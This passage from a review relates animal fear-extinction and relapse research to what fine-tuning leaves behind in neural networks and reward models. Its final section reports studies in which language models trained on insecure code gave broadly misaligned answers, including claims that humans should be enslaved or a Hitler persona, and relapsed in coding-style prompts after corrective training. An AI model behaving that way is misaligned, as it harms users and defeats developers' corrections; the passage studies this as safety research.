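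They measured the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. The table gives the average response to the square paired with shock minus the response to the safe one, scaled by each person's response to the shock itself.

| Stage | With reminder | Without reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning, last half | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Extinction, last trial | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Next day, first trial | 0.22 | 0.17 |
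| Next day, last trial | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| After four shocks alone, first trial | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Fear returned in both groups overnight and again after the shocks. The groups did not differ significantly in spontaneous recovery (p = 0.35) or reinstatement (p = 0.93). Spontaneous recovery was slightly greater with the reminder, and a rough 95% confidence interval calculated from the reported figures runs from a benefit of about 0.2 standard deviations to a harm of about 0.5. A small benefit is still possible, but one as large as the meta-analysis suggested is unlikely with this procedure.

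The replication also revealed a problem with how the original study excluded participants. Schiller's team had left out people who did not clearly learn the fear or lose it, which is reasonable, since a fear that was never learned cannot return. But when Chalkia and colleagues applied the published rules, they had to exclude far more people than the original report had. Schiller's team then supplied different rules, and in 2018 published a correction stating that they had judged each participant's recordings qualitatively while collecting and analysing the data. Even the corrected rules do not match those judgements, since three people in the original sample fail them and nine of those left out meet them. Case-by-case judgements can favour the expected result without any intent to mislead.

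Chalkia and colleagues had to recruit 246 people for a final sample of 124, and 82 of the other 122 had not met the criteria for having learned the fear. Their result, like Schiller's, therefore applies to people who condition readily in a laboratory.

#### The state of the question

Reviewers still disagree about Schiller's experiment. Guo and colleagues present it as a demonstration of erasure. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How Fear Memory is Updated*, call the procedure promising but its results mixed. *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales* treats the procedure as a way to update a fear memory, but cites studies that found otherwise. The broadest survey, *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* (July 2026), is the least favourable, concluding that only a minority of later studies have reproduced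 the effect.

Defenders reply that a reminder makes a memory unstable only under certain conditions. In *Retrieval-Dependent Mechanisms Affecting Emotional Memory Persistence*, Vaverková, Milton and Merlo (2020) explain that the reminder must be surprising enough to show that the memory needs updating, but not so surprising that the brain stores a separate memory. The latent-cause model predicts much the same. Stronger memories also need longer reminders. In one experiment, three minutes in the training chamber destabilised an ordinary fear of the chamber, but a strong fear took ten minutes. The age of the memory matters too. Guo and colleagues describe work by Gräff and others in which extinction after a reminder removed a day-old fear in mice but not a month-old one, which is discouraging for patients whose fears are decades old.

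Some of the human evidence fits this defence. The 2026 review describes an experiment in which two reminders reduced spontaneous recovery but one or four did not. In another, the cue was a shape combined with a tone, and a reminder of the tone alone worked. These results may show the narrow conditions under which the effect is real, but we would also expect them if researchers tried many variations of an ineffective procedure and a few succeeded by chance.

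Vaverková and colleagues recognise that no result could count against the theory, because researchers conclude that a reminder destabilised the memory if it works and that the conditions were wrong if it fails. They argue that the field needs a sign of instability in the brain that researchers could measure separately from the later loss of fear. When they wrote, there was no direct way to observe that instability as it happened.

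Clinical trials have not settled the matter either. *Use of a Brief Fear Memory Reactivation Procedure for Enhancing Exposure Therapy* (Telch and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to specific phobias, and Chalkia and colleagues count the trial among the successes. Other researchers have given a drug instead of extinction training. In a small trial that Vaverková and colleagues describe, people with a phobia of spiders expected to have to pick up a tarantula. The experimenters stopped them just before they did and gave them propranolol, a drug that blocks some effects of adrenaline, and their fear declined. Other studies of propranolol have found little or no effect, so these results are inconsistent too.

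### Changes of schedule

#### Gradual extinction

Ordinary extinction removes the shock abruptly, so an animal can easily tell that something has changed. In 2013, Samuel Gershman, Monfils and others tried to hide the change. One group of rats still received occasional shocks with the tone early in extinction, at longer and longer intervals until the shocks stopped. A second group received the same number of shocks at shorter and shorter intervals before they stopped, and a third received ordinary extinction. Fear returned less in the first group, both after a delay and after shocks without the tone. The researchers did not test renewal.

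They took the result to mean that the rats had updated the old memory because nothing had prompted them to form a new one. The second group is an important control because it shows that a few shocks during extinction are not enough and that their order matters. But the result could occur without erasure. A rat in the gradual group has learned that a long period of safety can follow a shock, so a shock during the reinstatement test no longer signals that training has resumed. In the second group, the intervals between shocks got shorter, so a shock would still signal that more were coming. This explanation, which is similar to the reasoning behind Bouton's experiments with occasional food, accounts well for reinstatement but less well for spontaneous recovery, where no shock precedes the test.

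The 2026 review describes an experiment with 72 people in which shocks during extinction reduced the later return of fear, whether or not the shocks came with the cue. The test took place only ten minutes after extinction, so it provides little evidence about whether the effect is permanent.

#### Extinction in several contexts

If an animal learns that the cue is harmless in one room, an obvious remedy is to repeat the lesson in other rooms. Carpenter and colleagues cite several laboratory studies in which varying the setting or the cue during extinction reduced renewal, and several studies of exposure therapy for phobias in which such variation had the same effect.

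Both accounts of extinction can explain this. In Bouton's account, a new chamber is more likely to resemble one of several extinction chambers than a single one, so the animal retrieves the extinction memory more easily. The Rescorla-Wagner model with the chamber included predicts some erasure as well. In the earlier example, the tone kept a weight of 0.25 after extinction in chamber B. Further extinction in chamber C would halve that to 0.125, and a fourth chamber would halve it again.

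Spontaneous recovery could help to show whether extinction in several contexts erases the original fear learning or makes the extinction learning easier to retrieve, because fear should recover little if little of the original learning is left. In one human experiment that the 2026 review describes, fear returned after a delay in people who had undergone extinction in several contexts, just as it did in those who had stayed in one context throughout or moved to a single new one. That favours better retrieval over erasure, although it is only one experiment. On present evidence, varying the context reduces renewal in particular.

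#### Much longer extinction

Renewal can survive 100 extinction trials, but in 2003 Denniston, Chang and Miller found that it was weaker after 800 trials than after 160. The extra trials may have caused the late erasure that An and colleagues proposed from their recordings in the amygdala, or they may have produced inhibition strong enough to carry over to other chambers. A test of renewal alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

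The spacing of extinction trials also seems to matter. According to the 2026 review, an experiment with 120 people found that one long block of extinction left less fear at later tests than several short blocks separated in time. Ordinary learning, by contrast, usually lasts longer when practice is spread out.

#### A new outcome in place of the old one

Extinction teaches an animal that nothing will happen, which may be less memorable than learning that something else will. In people, counterconditioning may use a funny film clip as the new outcome. Novelty-facilitated extinction uses something neutral but unexpected, such as a sound.

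The 2026 review lists two studies in which counterconditioning reduced spontaneous recovery more than ordinary extinction did, and three that did not reproduce the benefit. In one of those three, a novel outcome worked better than the pleasant one used in counterconditioning. Bouton reports that fear can return after counterconditioning, so a pleasant outcome does not reliably erase the old memory. Success with a novel outcome would not be evidence of erasure either. Under the latent-cause model, a conspicuous change might leave the old memory intact and add a new one that is easier to retrieve.

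#### Reminders of extinction

Another approach assumes that the old fear survives and aims to maintain its suppression. One method is to present a neutral stimulus during extinction and use it later as a retrieval cue, which Carpenter and colleagues report has reduced the return of fear in laboratory and clinical studies. Another is to give brief reminders after extinction. *Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and behavioral interventions targeted to its reactivation* describes rats that underwent extinction, passed a test a day later and then had a three-minute reminder session each week. They showed no spontaneous recovery when tested again 28 days after the first test.

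The researchers designed the reminders to strengthen the extinction memory because they assumed it would otherwise fade and stop suppressing the old fear. An experimenter who saw only that final test might conclude that the fear was permanently gone.

### Extinction in young animals

Relapse is most consistently absent in very young animals, even without a special extinction schedule. In experiments that Jee Hyun Kim and Rick Richardson began publishing in 2007, rats that learned a fear and had it extinguished at about 17 days old showed little or no renewal or reinstatement, while rats a week older relapsed much as adults do.

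Nadine Gogolla and colleagues linked this change in 2009 to perineuronal nets, lattices of sugar-coated proteins that form around certain neurons as the brain matures and limit how much their connections can change. In mice, the nets in the amygdala appeared at about the age when extinguished fear began to return. The team then injected adult mice with an enzyme that breaks down the nets. Mice injected before conditioning showed neither spontaneous recovery nor renewal after extinction, like young animals, but in mice injected after conditioning, the fear returned as usual.

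The nets seem to affect how the brain first stores a fear, not just to hold an existing memory in place, because dissolving them after the fear was learned did not allow extinction to erase it. Whether a correction can erase an error may therefore depend partly on conditions when the error was learned. For a patient, removing the nets after a trauma would be too late.

The absence of relapse in infant rats may not mean that extinction erased the fear memory. A 17-day-old rat has an immature hippocampus and may barely register which chamber it is in. Like the sea slugs, it could therefore fail to show renewal even with its old memory intact. Young rats also forget quickly, which makes the absence of spontaneous recovery harder to interpret unless rats of the same age that had no extinction still show the fear. Reinstatement in adults depends on fear of the chamber, so infants that learn poorly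 about chambers might not show reinstatement either. The enzyme experiment is harder to explain this way because the mice were adults with a mature hippocampus. It is better evidence that the state of the amygdala matters, though it also relies on the absence of relapse.

### Why a missing relapse is weak evidence

Guo and colleagues use spontaneous recovery, reinstatement and renewal to test whether a memory is gone. If a rat becomes afraid of an extinguished tone again without new tone-shock pairings, and does not become equally afraid of a tone that never predicted shock, some of the original learning must have survived. If the rat stays calm, the result shows only that this particular test did not bring the fear back.

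If a rat shows no fear when tested after extinction, how strongly that supports erasure depends on how reliably the test detects surviving fear. Suppose that erasure and survival seem equally likely before the test, and that the test brings out a surviving fear 60% of the time. If the fear does not return, the probability that it has survived falls from 50% to 29%. If the test brings out a surviving fear only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to 44%. Running more tests helps, but each adds less evidence if they share a weakness. For example, tests of renewal and reinstatement are both less likely to reveal surviving fear in an animal that learns little about places.

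The treatment can also weaken the test. A new room is a less demanding test for an animal that underwent extinction in several rooms than for one that underwent it in a single room, and a month's delay is less demanding with weekly reminders. A fair test would change something the treatment had not covered.

Whether a procedure appears to prevent fear from returning can also depend on how fear is measured. The 2026 review describes an experiment on a variant of the reminder procedure in which skin conductance suggested that fear had not returned in some participants. But the startle reflex, which is stronger when a person is afraid, showed that fear had returned in every group.

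Checking a fine-tuned reward model involves the same difficulty. If the old preference for long answers reappears on one kind of prompt, the repair has not removed it everywhere. A thousand correct scores on prompts like those in the repair data are much weaker evidence that the preference is completely gone.

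## What fine-tuning leaves behind in neural networks

A fine-tuned network is easier to examine than a rat. Researchers can read every weight, copy the network at any point in training and test the copy repeatedly. Unlike a rat, a network with frozen weights does not change when tested. Several teams have used these advantages to study what survives after behaviour changes in image classifiers, language models and small networks trained on artificial data. None studied a reward model, so their results apply to reward models only by analogy.

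### Counterparts of relapse

| Relapse in animals | Closest counterpart in a fine-tuned network |
|---|---|
| Renewal | The old output returns on inputs unlike the correction data |
| Reinstatement | The old output returns after further training on related data that do not teach it directly |
| Rapid reacquisition | The network relearns the old output from the old data faster than a comparable network first learns it |
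| Spontaneous recovery | None while the weights are frozen, but possible if training continues on other data |

The match is loosest for spontaneous recovery, because a saved reward model gives the same scores a year later. An old error might still seem to return with time, because the policy's answers can drift away from those in the correction data as it trains. That would be renewal, since the reward model's inputs changed while its weights stayed the same. A closer counterpart of spontaneous recovery would require the reward model's weights to keep changing without the old data, as they do when developers continue fine-tuning it for another purpose.

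### Rescorla-Wagner as gradient descent

The Rescorla-Wagner rule is itself a way of training a very simple network. Suppose the network has no hidden layers and its prediction is ŷ = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is 1 if stimulus i is present and 0 if it is absent. Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces a measure of error called the loss. With squared error, this gives:

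loss = ½(y − ŷ)²

change in wᵢ = λ × (y − ŷ) × xᵢ

The second line is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, so the earlier example of the tone and the chambers also describes exactly how such a network learns. *Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) credits Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto with noticing in 1981 that psychologists and engineers were using the same rule.

A reward model differs in its loss and in its number of layers. The Bradley-Terry loss for a pair of answers is −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), which sets no target for either score. Squared error pushes a prediction back if it overshoots, whereas this loss keeps pushing the two scores apart throughout training, though ever more weakly. If people preferred the shorter answer in every correction pair, fine-tuning would push the model past indifference to length and teach it to prefer short answers, replacing the old error with a different one.

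A deep network's hidden layers compute the features that its final layer turns into a score. In the simple network, the features are fixed, so an association can be stored only in the weights applied to them. Fine-tuning a deep network can change the final layer, the features or both, so an association learned earlier may remain in the hidden layers after the output has stopped depending on it.

### Information that the output no longer uses

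Researchers usually look for traces of earlier learning with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the hidden states of a frozen network. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, call a fall in the network's own accuracy on an old task shallow forgetting and a fall in the probe's accuracy deep forgetting. When they trained image networks on a series of tasks, shallow forgetting was usually much larger than deep forgetting. Networks that started from pretrained weights showed almost no deep forgetting. This is relevant to reward models because developers usually build them from pretrained language models.

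A classifier's outputs can differ widely from what probes recover from its internal features. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested methods for making an image classifier forget one of ten classes. With three of these methods, the classifiers never labeled the forgotten class correctly, yet probes identified it 70% to 83% of the time. Those figures overstate what the network retained about that class specifically, because features learned from the other nine classes might separate the tenth fairly well. The right comparison is a classifier never trained on the forgotten class.

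*Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) describes training language models on random labels for a task they could already do, which is closer to relabelling. The models' probe accuracy hardly changed. In *Lost or Hidden?* (2026), a simple linear realignment of an image network's features restored most, but not all, of the performance it had lost on an earlier task. Most of the old information had moved to where the old readout could not use it, and some had degraded.

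The idea of hidden memories can be taken too far. Gradient descent changes a weight by adding to it, so a network's final weights are a sum of contributions from every training step. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) describes a network that learned to tell apart handwritten digits, then items of clothing, and lost the first skill. The contributions from the digits remain in the sum indefinitely, and the paper compares reactivating them to switching on tagged cells in an amnesic animal. But past contributions also remain in the simplest Rescorla-Wagner model, where extinction returns the tone's weight to zero. That zero is the sum of the rise during conditioning and the fall during extinction, and only someone with a record of the training could separate the two.

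Lanzillotta and colleagues also identify weight decay as a way to remove what remains of a forgotten class. Many developers use this technique, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. In their theory, the average feature of a forgotten class then shrinks by a factor of (1 − ηλ) per step, where η is the learning rate and λ here is the strength of the decay. With η at 0.0001 and λ at 0.1, it would halve about every 69,000 steps. The class may stay readable for longer than this suggests, because weight decay also limits the growth of the features that obscure it. Mixing a small sample of old data into the new training preserved the old features, even when the sample was too small to preserve the old outputs. Developers who add correction pairs to their original data, as Baldo and colleagues did, may therefore help preserve the features behind the error.

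### A grammar with half its rules deleted

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how long such traces last in small language models trained on an artificial grammar. Each sequence starts as one of 24 symbols. In each of four rounds, rules replace every symbol with a pair of symbols, which produces a sequence of 16. The network sees only this final sequence. Each replaced symbol has six interchangeable pairs, like six ways of wording the same thing. No two symbols share a pair, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the final sequence to the hidden symbols.

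After training the network for a million steps on the full grammar, the team deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol at every level and fine-tuned the network on sequences that used only the remaining rules. This is closer to extinction than to relabelling, because the deleted rules stopped occurring but the loss did not specifically penalise them and no new rules replaced them.

Before fine-tuning, about half of the rules in the sequences the network generated were ones the team would later delete. That share soon fell almost to zero, first at the lowest level and last at the top. The time this took at each level was roughly proportional to k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of rules kept per symbol and ℓ is the level. With three rules kept, each level therefore took about 1.7 times as long as the one below. Luo and colleagues link this to the training signal, which is smaller at higher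 levels because rules there correlate more weakly with any single token. Their calculation applies only to the lowest level, and they don't explain why it also fits the others.

The network's hidden states changed much later than its output. The team replaced one kept pair in a sequence with a deleted pair that meant the same thing, then compared the hidden states for the two versions. A similarity of 1 means that the network treats the two wordings as equivalent. The similarity stayed near 1 after the network had stopped producing deleted rules, and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training. Until then, the network could still use a passage written with deleted rules to predict a continuation written with kept ones.

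#### Why there are two speeds

Luo and colleagues attribute the two stages to different kinds of movement in the weights. They trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that makes each update roughly the same size, set by the learning rate η. If successive updates push a weight in the same direction, it moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If their directions are random, much of the movement cancels out and the distance grows only as η√t. The number of steps needed to move a weight by a distance D is therefore:

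- t ≈ D / η for a steady push
- t ≈ (D / η)² for random movement

Both patterns appeared in the experiment. Across a tenfold range of learning rates η, the time to suppress the output scaled as 1/η, and the time to lose the representations scaled as 1/η². With a learning rate ten times lower, the network takes ten times as long to suppress the output and a hundred times as long to lose the representations. Developers who lower the learning rate to correct a network gently would widen the gap between the two stages.

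In a second test, the team changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely. The share of deleted rules levelled off at a small value, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression was not the cause. Weight decay could make the representations disappear sooner, and a pull towards the pretrained weights delayed or prevented their disappearance. Neither changed the speed of the initial suppression.

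An and colleagues proposed that suppression also comes before erasure in the rat amygdala. In the grammar, though, erasure comes from noise, which does not target errors. The noise presumably also wears away useful abilities that the fine-tuning data do not exercise, so training until an old error is gone could remove some of those abilities too.

#### Relearning the deleted rules

Luo and colleagues also tested for rapid reacquisition. They took copies of the network from different points in fine-tuning, retrained them on the full grammar, and counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the output at each level. They compared these copies with the same kind of network trained from random weights. A copy taken between the fast and slow stages of fine-tuning relearned the deleted rules at the upper three levels faster than the new network learned them, with the largest advantage at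 the top. A copy taken after the slow stage was faster than the new network only at the top level and slower at the others. These results come from a single run.

The lowest level was an exception throughout. A new network learns the rules at that level in very few steps, but a fine-tuned network first has to undo the suppression, so relearning was slower from every starting point. As with Bouton's rats, slow relearning therefore did not mean the old learning was gone.

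At every level, relearning also took longer after more fine-tuning, and this increase began while the representations were still intact. Fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable after they had almost vanished from the output, which closely parallels Pavlov's "silent extinction beyond the zero."

#### A test for renewal

There was no sign of renewal with the same grammar, as old material in the prompt did not bring back the old output. Luo and colleagues gave the fine-tuned network the first half of a sequence from the full grammar and let it write the rest. About half of the rules used in the first half were deleted ones, but almost all of those within the second half were kept ones. Some corrected language models, however, do misbehave again on prompts that resemble their earlier training data.

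Much later in fine-tuning, deleted rules became more common at the point where the two halves join, because the network could no longer interpret a first half that contained deleted rules. It generated second halves that did not fit, and some of these happened to match a deleted rule. The increase came from these new errors rather than from a return of the old tendency.

### English and French

Luo and colleagues repeated the main measurements with natural language. They trained a model of about 34 million parameters on documents that switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model almost stopped writing French long before step 100, but its representations of French began to deteriorate only after about that step, when it became less able to distinguish a French sentence from the same words in scrambled order.

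Relearning slowed at about the same point. A copy taken at step 100 recovered its French almost immediately when it trained on both languages again, but copies taken from step 1,000 onwards needed nearly as much training as a model that had only learned English. Fine-tuning on French produced the same pattern with the languages reversed. The pattern also held for English and Turkish, which are much less alike than English and French.

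French was hidden but intact only briefly. A hundred steps used about 3.3 million tokens, or 0.1% of the text in the original training. In the grammar, by contrast, the representations lasted orders of magnitude longer than the behaviour. When the team fine-tuned existing coding models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to use one formatting style, a similar separation appeared only in some cases. The two stages are therefore likely to occur elsewhere, but the grammar is a poor guide to the gap between them in other networks.

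### Forgetting that reverses itself

Fine-tuning can also restore what it has hidden. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a billion-parameter language model on 100 news articles in a fixed order and repeated the cycle five times. In the second cycle, the model's predictions of the first article got worse until about the sixtieth article, then began to improve. By the time the first article returned, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten in that cycle. It showed no such recovery when the order was random.

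The effect probably occurs because the model comes to represent neighbouring articles in similar ways, so training on one partly restores the next. This makes the effect more like reinstatement than spontaneous recovery.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, produced a closer counterpart of spontaneous recovery. They invented 4,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. They split the possible answers for each attribute into two halves, then gave the 2,000 people in group A answers from the first half and the 2,000 in group B answers from the second. They trained a small transformer, the standard type of language model, until it recalled every fact, then fine-tuned it on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second half.

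Recall of group A's facts collapsed to 12%, partly recovered as the network learned about the new people, and then slowly declined. In a second network, with the extra layers that ordinary language models have, recall fell to 53%, rose to 93% and later declined to 75%. Neither network was trained on group A again. Recall of group B's facts was largely unaffected, and the collapse did not happen when the new people's answers came from both halves.

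At its lowest point, the first network had lost access to most of group A's facts but still stored them. Among only the answers in the first half, it still ranked the correct one highest for 86% of the facts. It answered wrongly because it favoured answers from the second half.

#### How the old facts return

Palit and colleagues explain the recovery with a smaller model. Its first layer turns a question into a hidden state, a list of numbers, and its second layer reads the answer from that state. Questions about different people's birthplaces have much in common, so part of the input is the same for everyone. When all the new answers lie in one half, every new fact pushes this common part in the same direction, and the hidden states of old and new facts move together. Leaving out smaller terms:

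rate of change of an old hidden state = −α × average error on the new facts

Here α is the overlap between the inputs for any two facts. The shift biases the network toward the second half of the answers but barely changes the positions of the old hidden states relative to one another.

The recovery depends on normalisation, a standard step that rescales every hidden state to the same length. Suppose the part of a hidden state that is specific to one fact has length 1 and the common shift, at right angles to it, has length 3. The total length is √10, so rescaling to length 1 reduces the specific part to about 0.32, although the weights that produce it are intact. Shrinking the specific parts helps at first, because those for the new people point to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the right answers, the shift shrinks parts that are now useful, so training reduces it. Since old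 and new facts share the shift, the old facts become readable again. In the smaller model without normalisation, the old facts never became readable again.

The slow decline has a separate cause. Each new fact also changes the old hidden states in small ways that differ from one old fact to another, and nothing reverses those changes. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the part of the change shared by all the old facts from the first network's outputs, only the slow decline remained.

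The timing of the recovery depended on how far the new learning had progressed. Changing the learning rate and batch size moved the lowest point from step 34 to step 100, but it always came when the network recalled between 36% and 44% of the new facts. When there were fewer new people, the lowest point came later in the process of learning about them.

#### A pretrained language model

Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model that could already recall many real facts. They tracked 422 of these facts, 87% of which the model recalled before fine-tuning. The new facts were about invented people in one run and, in the other, about real products whose manufacturers the model could not name.

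| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Old facts recalled after the edit | New facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% |

The edit removed the largest component of the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect. The edit also reduced recall of the new facts. However, the edited model recalled more of the old facts than the model had at an earlier stage of training with equal recall of the new ones, so the edit did not simply return the model to that stage.

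Continued training brought back only some of the old facts after the model learned about invented people, and none after it learned about real products. Palit and colleagues suggest that a product's type is a clue to its manufacturer, so the common shift keeps helping the model and training never removes it. The two sets of facts also differed in other ways, and the team tested only one pretrained model.

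This differs from spontaneous recovery in two ways. The new facts did not contradict the old ones, so the network was not undergoing extinction. The recovery also came from further training, and waiting would not have restored anything. But the result shows that old learning can seem to be gone when tested at one point in fine-tuning, even though more of the same fine-tuning would bring it back.

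### Extinction without recovery

Some networks show extinction without any recovery. Qiao studied linear transformers, which keep a running memory of the text they are reading. The memory is a matrix S. In one common version, reading a cue k paired with an outcome v changes it as follows:

change in S = β × kᵀ(v − kS)

Here kS is the outcome the memory predicts for the cue and β is a learning rate, so this is the Rescorla-Wagner rule for several outcomes at once. Unlike fine-tuning, this learning leaves the network's trained weights fixed and lasts only as long as the text.

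Presenting the cue with no outcome drives the prediction towards zero. Qiao proves that the prediction cannot then recover if the memory is a single matrix of this kind and all later cues are orthogonal to the extinguished one. A later cue changes the prediction for an earlier one only in proportion to the overlap between their patterns, and orthogonal patterns have no overlap. The proof does not cover overlapping cues or networks with several layers, and Qiao tested trained networks for recovery in those cases.

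In two-layer networks, the extinguished response at first seemed to recover by 8.11% of its original size. Qiao then added a control cue that had never appeared in the text, because the networks tended to predict the text's only outcome whatever the cue. Qiao also tested only at text positions used in training, because the networks' codes for later positions still had their random starting values. With both controls, the rise was 0.29%, and none of the 20 settings, which covered 60 networks in total, had a larger average rise.

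Relearning gave no sign of a surviving memory either. In the basic memory without trained layers, one new pairing after extinction produced 1.06 times the response that one pairing produced for a fresh cue. However, neither the proof nor the recovery tests included an equivalent of an extinction chamber. The same rule leaves part of the old weight in place when a new stimulus is present throughout the correction, as it did for the tone in chamber B. The trained networks were also very small, with one or two layers.

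Vafidis and Rangel (2024), in *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases*, built a network modelled on cells in the cortex, in which extinction works by unlearning and there is no spontaneous recovery. The network relearned an extinguished association faster than it learned to connect the same cue with a new outcome, because its cells still responded weakly to the cue after its expectation of the original outcome had almost gone. This suggests that fast relearning can come from incomplete erasure and does not require an intact memory, although the paper's discussion lists faster reacquisition among the effects that the model cannot produce.

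### Applying these results to reward models

The reversible collapse would probably look different in a reward model. A language model chooses among many possible answers, so a shift towards some of them can hide the rest. A reward model gives each answer a single score. If its final layer is linear, a shift common to all answers adds about the same amount to every score and cancels when two answers are compared. Normalisation would still shrink the differences between scores. With the lengths used above, a two-point lead for the longer answer would fall to about 0.6 points, and the predicted chance that people prefer it would fall from 88% to 65%. The preference for longer answers would temporarily look weaker, but it would not disappear or reverse.

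Unlike deleting rules, relabelling also contradicts the old training. Luo and colleagues came closer to relabelling when they redrew all the rules at one level of the grammar. The network soon fell back on patterns that did not depend on that level, then learned the new rules much more slowly. Their probe measured how well the hidden states fitted the new rules, so it could not show whether the old rules had survived.

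The biggest difficulty in telling erasure from suppression is that a reward model can represent a feature without rewarding it. It may need to represent an answer's length to judge whether the answer is complete, and the error is only the extra credit it gives for length. A probe could therefore read length from a corrected model's hidden states whether or not the old preference had survived. Fast relearning would also be ambiguous, because a model that already represents length could quickly learn to reward it even if fine-tuning had completely removed the old preference.

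A better test would compare two reward models built from the same language model. Researchers would train one on data that favoured long answers and then correct it, and train the other on balanced data from the start. Once both models rewarded length equally, the researchers would train them on the same small set of pairs that favoured long answers. If the corrected model acquired the length preference faster, some trace of the old preference probably survived. The researchers should also teach both models an unrelated bias, in case the corrected model had become quicker to learn any new preference.

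## Corrected language models that misbehave again in old contexts

Emergent misalignment occurs when a language model trained to behave badly on one narrow task also behaves badly in many unrelated situations. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), models trained to write insecure code sometimes claimed that humans should be enslaved.

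Further training on good conduct removes most of this behaviour from ordinary conversation. Researchers can then test the corrected model on prompts that resemble the original bad training. This test is the closest thing in language models to an ABA renewal experiment.

### Good conduct after insecure code

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) ran this test on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They trained each model to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user, and then trained it on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. They then asked it eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, 100 times each. They repeated the procedure with three training runs.

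The models answered each question both on its own, as in ordinary chat, and after a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) telling them to format the answer as Python code. The question corresponds to the cue in an animal experiment, the coding format to the training chamber, and ordinary chat to the extinction chamber.

After 10,000 chat examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. In the coding format, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, which Dubiński and colleagues describe as ten times the plain rate. GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave none. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern, and DeepSeek-V3.1 still misbehaved in the coding format after about 43,000 chat examples. Other reminders of programming also raised the rate, so the behaviour did not depend on one particular wording.

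The team calls this conditional misalignment because it appears only when the prompt shares features with the bad training. Only 0.41% of GPT-4o's answers were still misaligned, though, which is about ten in 2,400 if the figure covers all three training runs, and these were concentrated in two of the eight questions. In the original experiments on emergent misalignment, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 65% of the time in coding contexts before any correction. The corrected model recovered less than a hundredth of that rate, whereas rats in ABA experiments can recover most of an extinguished response. The chat training evidently greatly reduced misalignment in coding contexts too.

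### Behaviour tied to a context from the start

Before extinction, a rat usually fears a tone about as much in one chamber as in another. But in those original experiments, before anyone had tried to correct it, GPT-4o misbehaved in 20% of its answers to plain questions and 65% of its answers in coding contexts. Even a correction that worked equally well in both contexts would therefore have left a gap between them.

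If chat training divides the odds of a misaligned answer by the same number in both contexts, we can roughly estimate that gap. Lowering the plain rate from 20% to 0.1% divides the odds by about 250, which in the coding context would lower the rate from 65% to 0.7%. Dubiński and colleagues report the final plain rate inconsistently. If it was a tenth of the observed coding rate, or 0.04%, the predicted coding rate would be about 0.3%. The observed 0.41% falls between the two predictions.

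The starting rates come from earlier experiments, whose coding prompts may have differed, so this calculation cannot rule out renewal. But it shows that the result could also occur without renewal, if GPT-4o learned the bad behaviour more strongly for coding prompts and then lost it at the same rate everywhere.

Dubiński and colleagues also mixed insecure code and good chat in a single training set, so no correction followed the bad training. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

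| Training | Model | Plain questions | Coding format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | At most 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixed, 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | At most 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Mixed, 90% insecure code | GPT-4o | At most 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Mixed, 90% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | At most 2.1% | 43.3% |

These models resemble a rat that has received shocks in one chamber and never in another. The rat never learned to fear the second chamber, so its calm there is not extinction. GPT-4o showed the same pattern when the team trained it on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish or seafood. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip and never to someone bored on a road trip.

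Testing with plain questions did not show how much these training histories differed. GPT-4o behaved almost perfectly on plain questions after both mixed and sequential training, but its misalignment rate in the coding format was 22.3% after mixed training and 0.41% after sequential training. In mixed training, the model kept learning the bad behaviour from the insecure examples throughout, whereas in sequential training those examples stopped before the chat examples began.

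A model's behaviour can even come to depend on an irrelevant sentence in the prompt. Riché and nielsrolf (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, taught models pairs of habits, such as answering in French and being playful, with the same unrelated sentence at the start of every training prompt. Without that sentence, the models showed some of the habits less or not at all. Changing the system prompt between training and testing also reduced emergent misalignment in some of their experiments. In one experiment, however, irrelevant prompts made the habits spread more widely. Even so, bad behaviour can decrease outside the training context without having been corrected.

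Some developers use this tendency deliberately in inoculation prompting. They add an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the bad training examples, hoping that the model will behave well without the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with data that had led GPT-4.1 to identify itself as Hitler in 31% of answers. After inoculation, seven of ten models did so at most 1% of the time without the instruction. With the instruction, the nine models in which the method had worked did so almost every time. Some instructions with the opposite meaning also brought the persona back, and a developer who tested only close paraphrases of the original instruction would have missed them.

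#### A control for conditional learning

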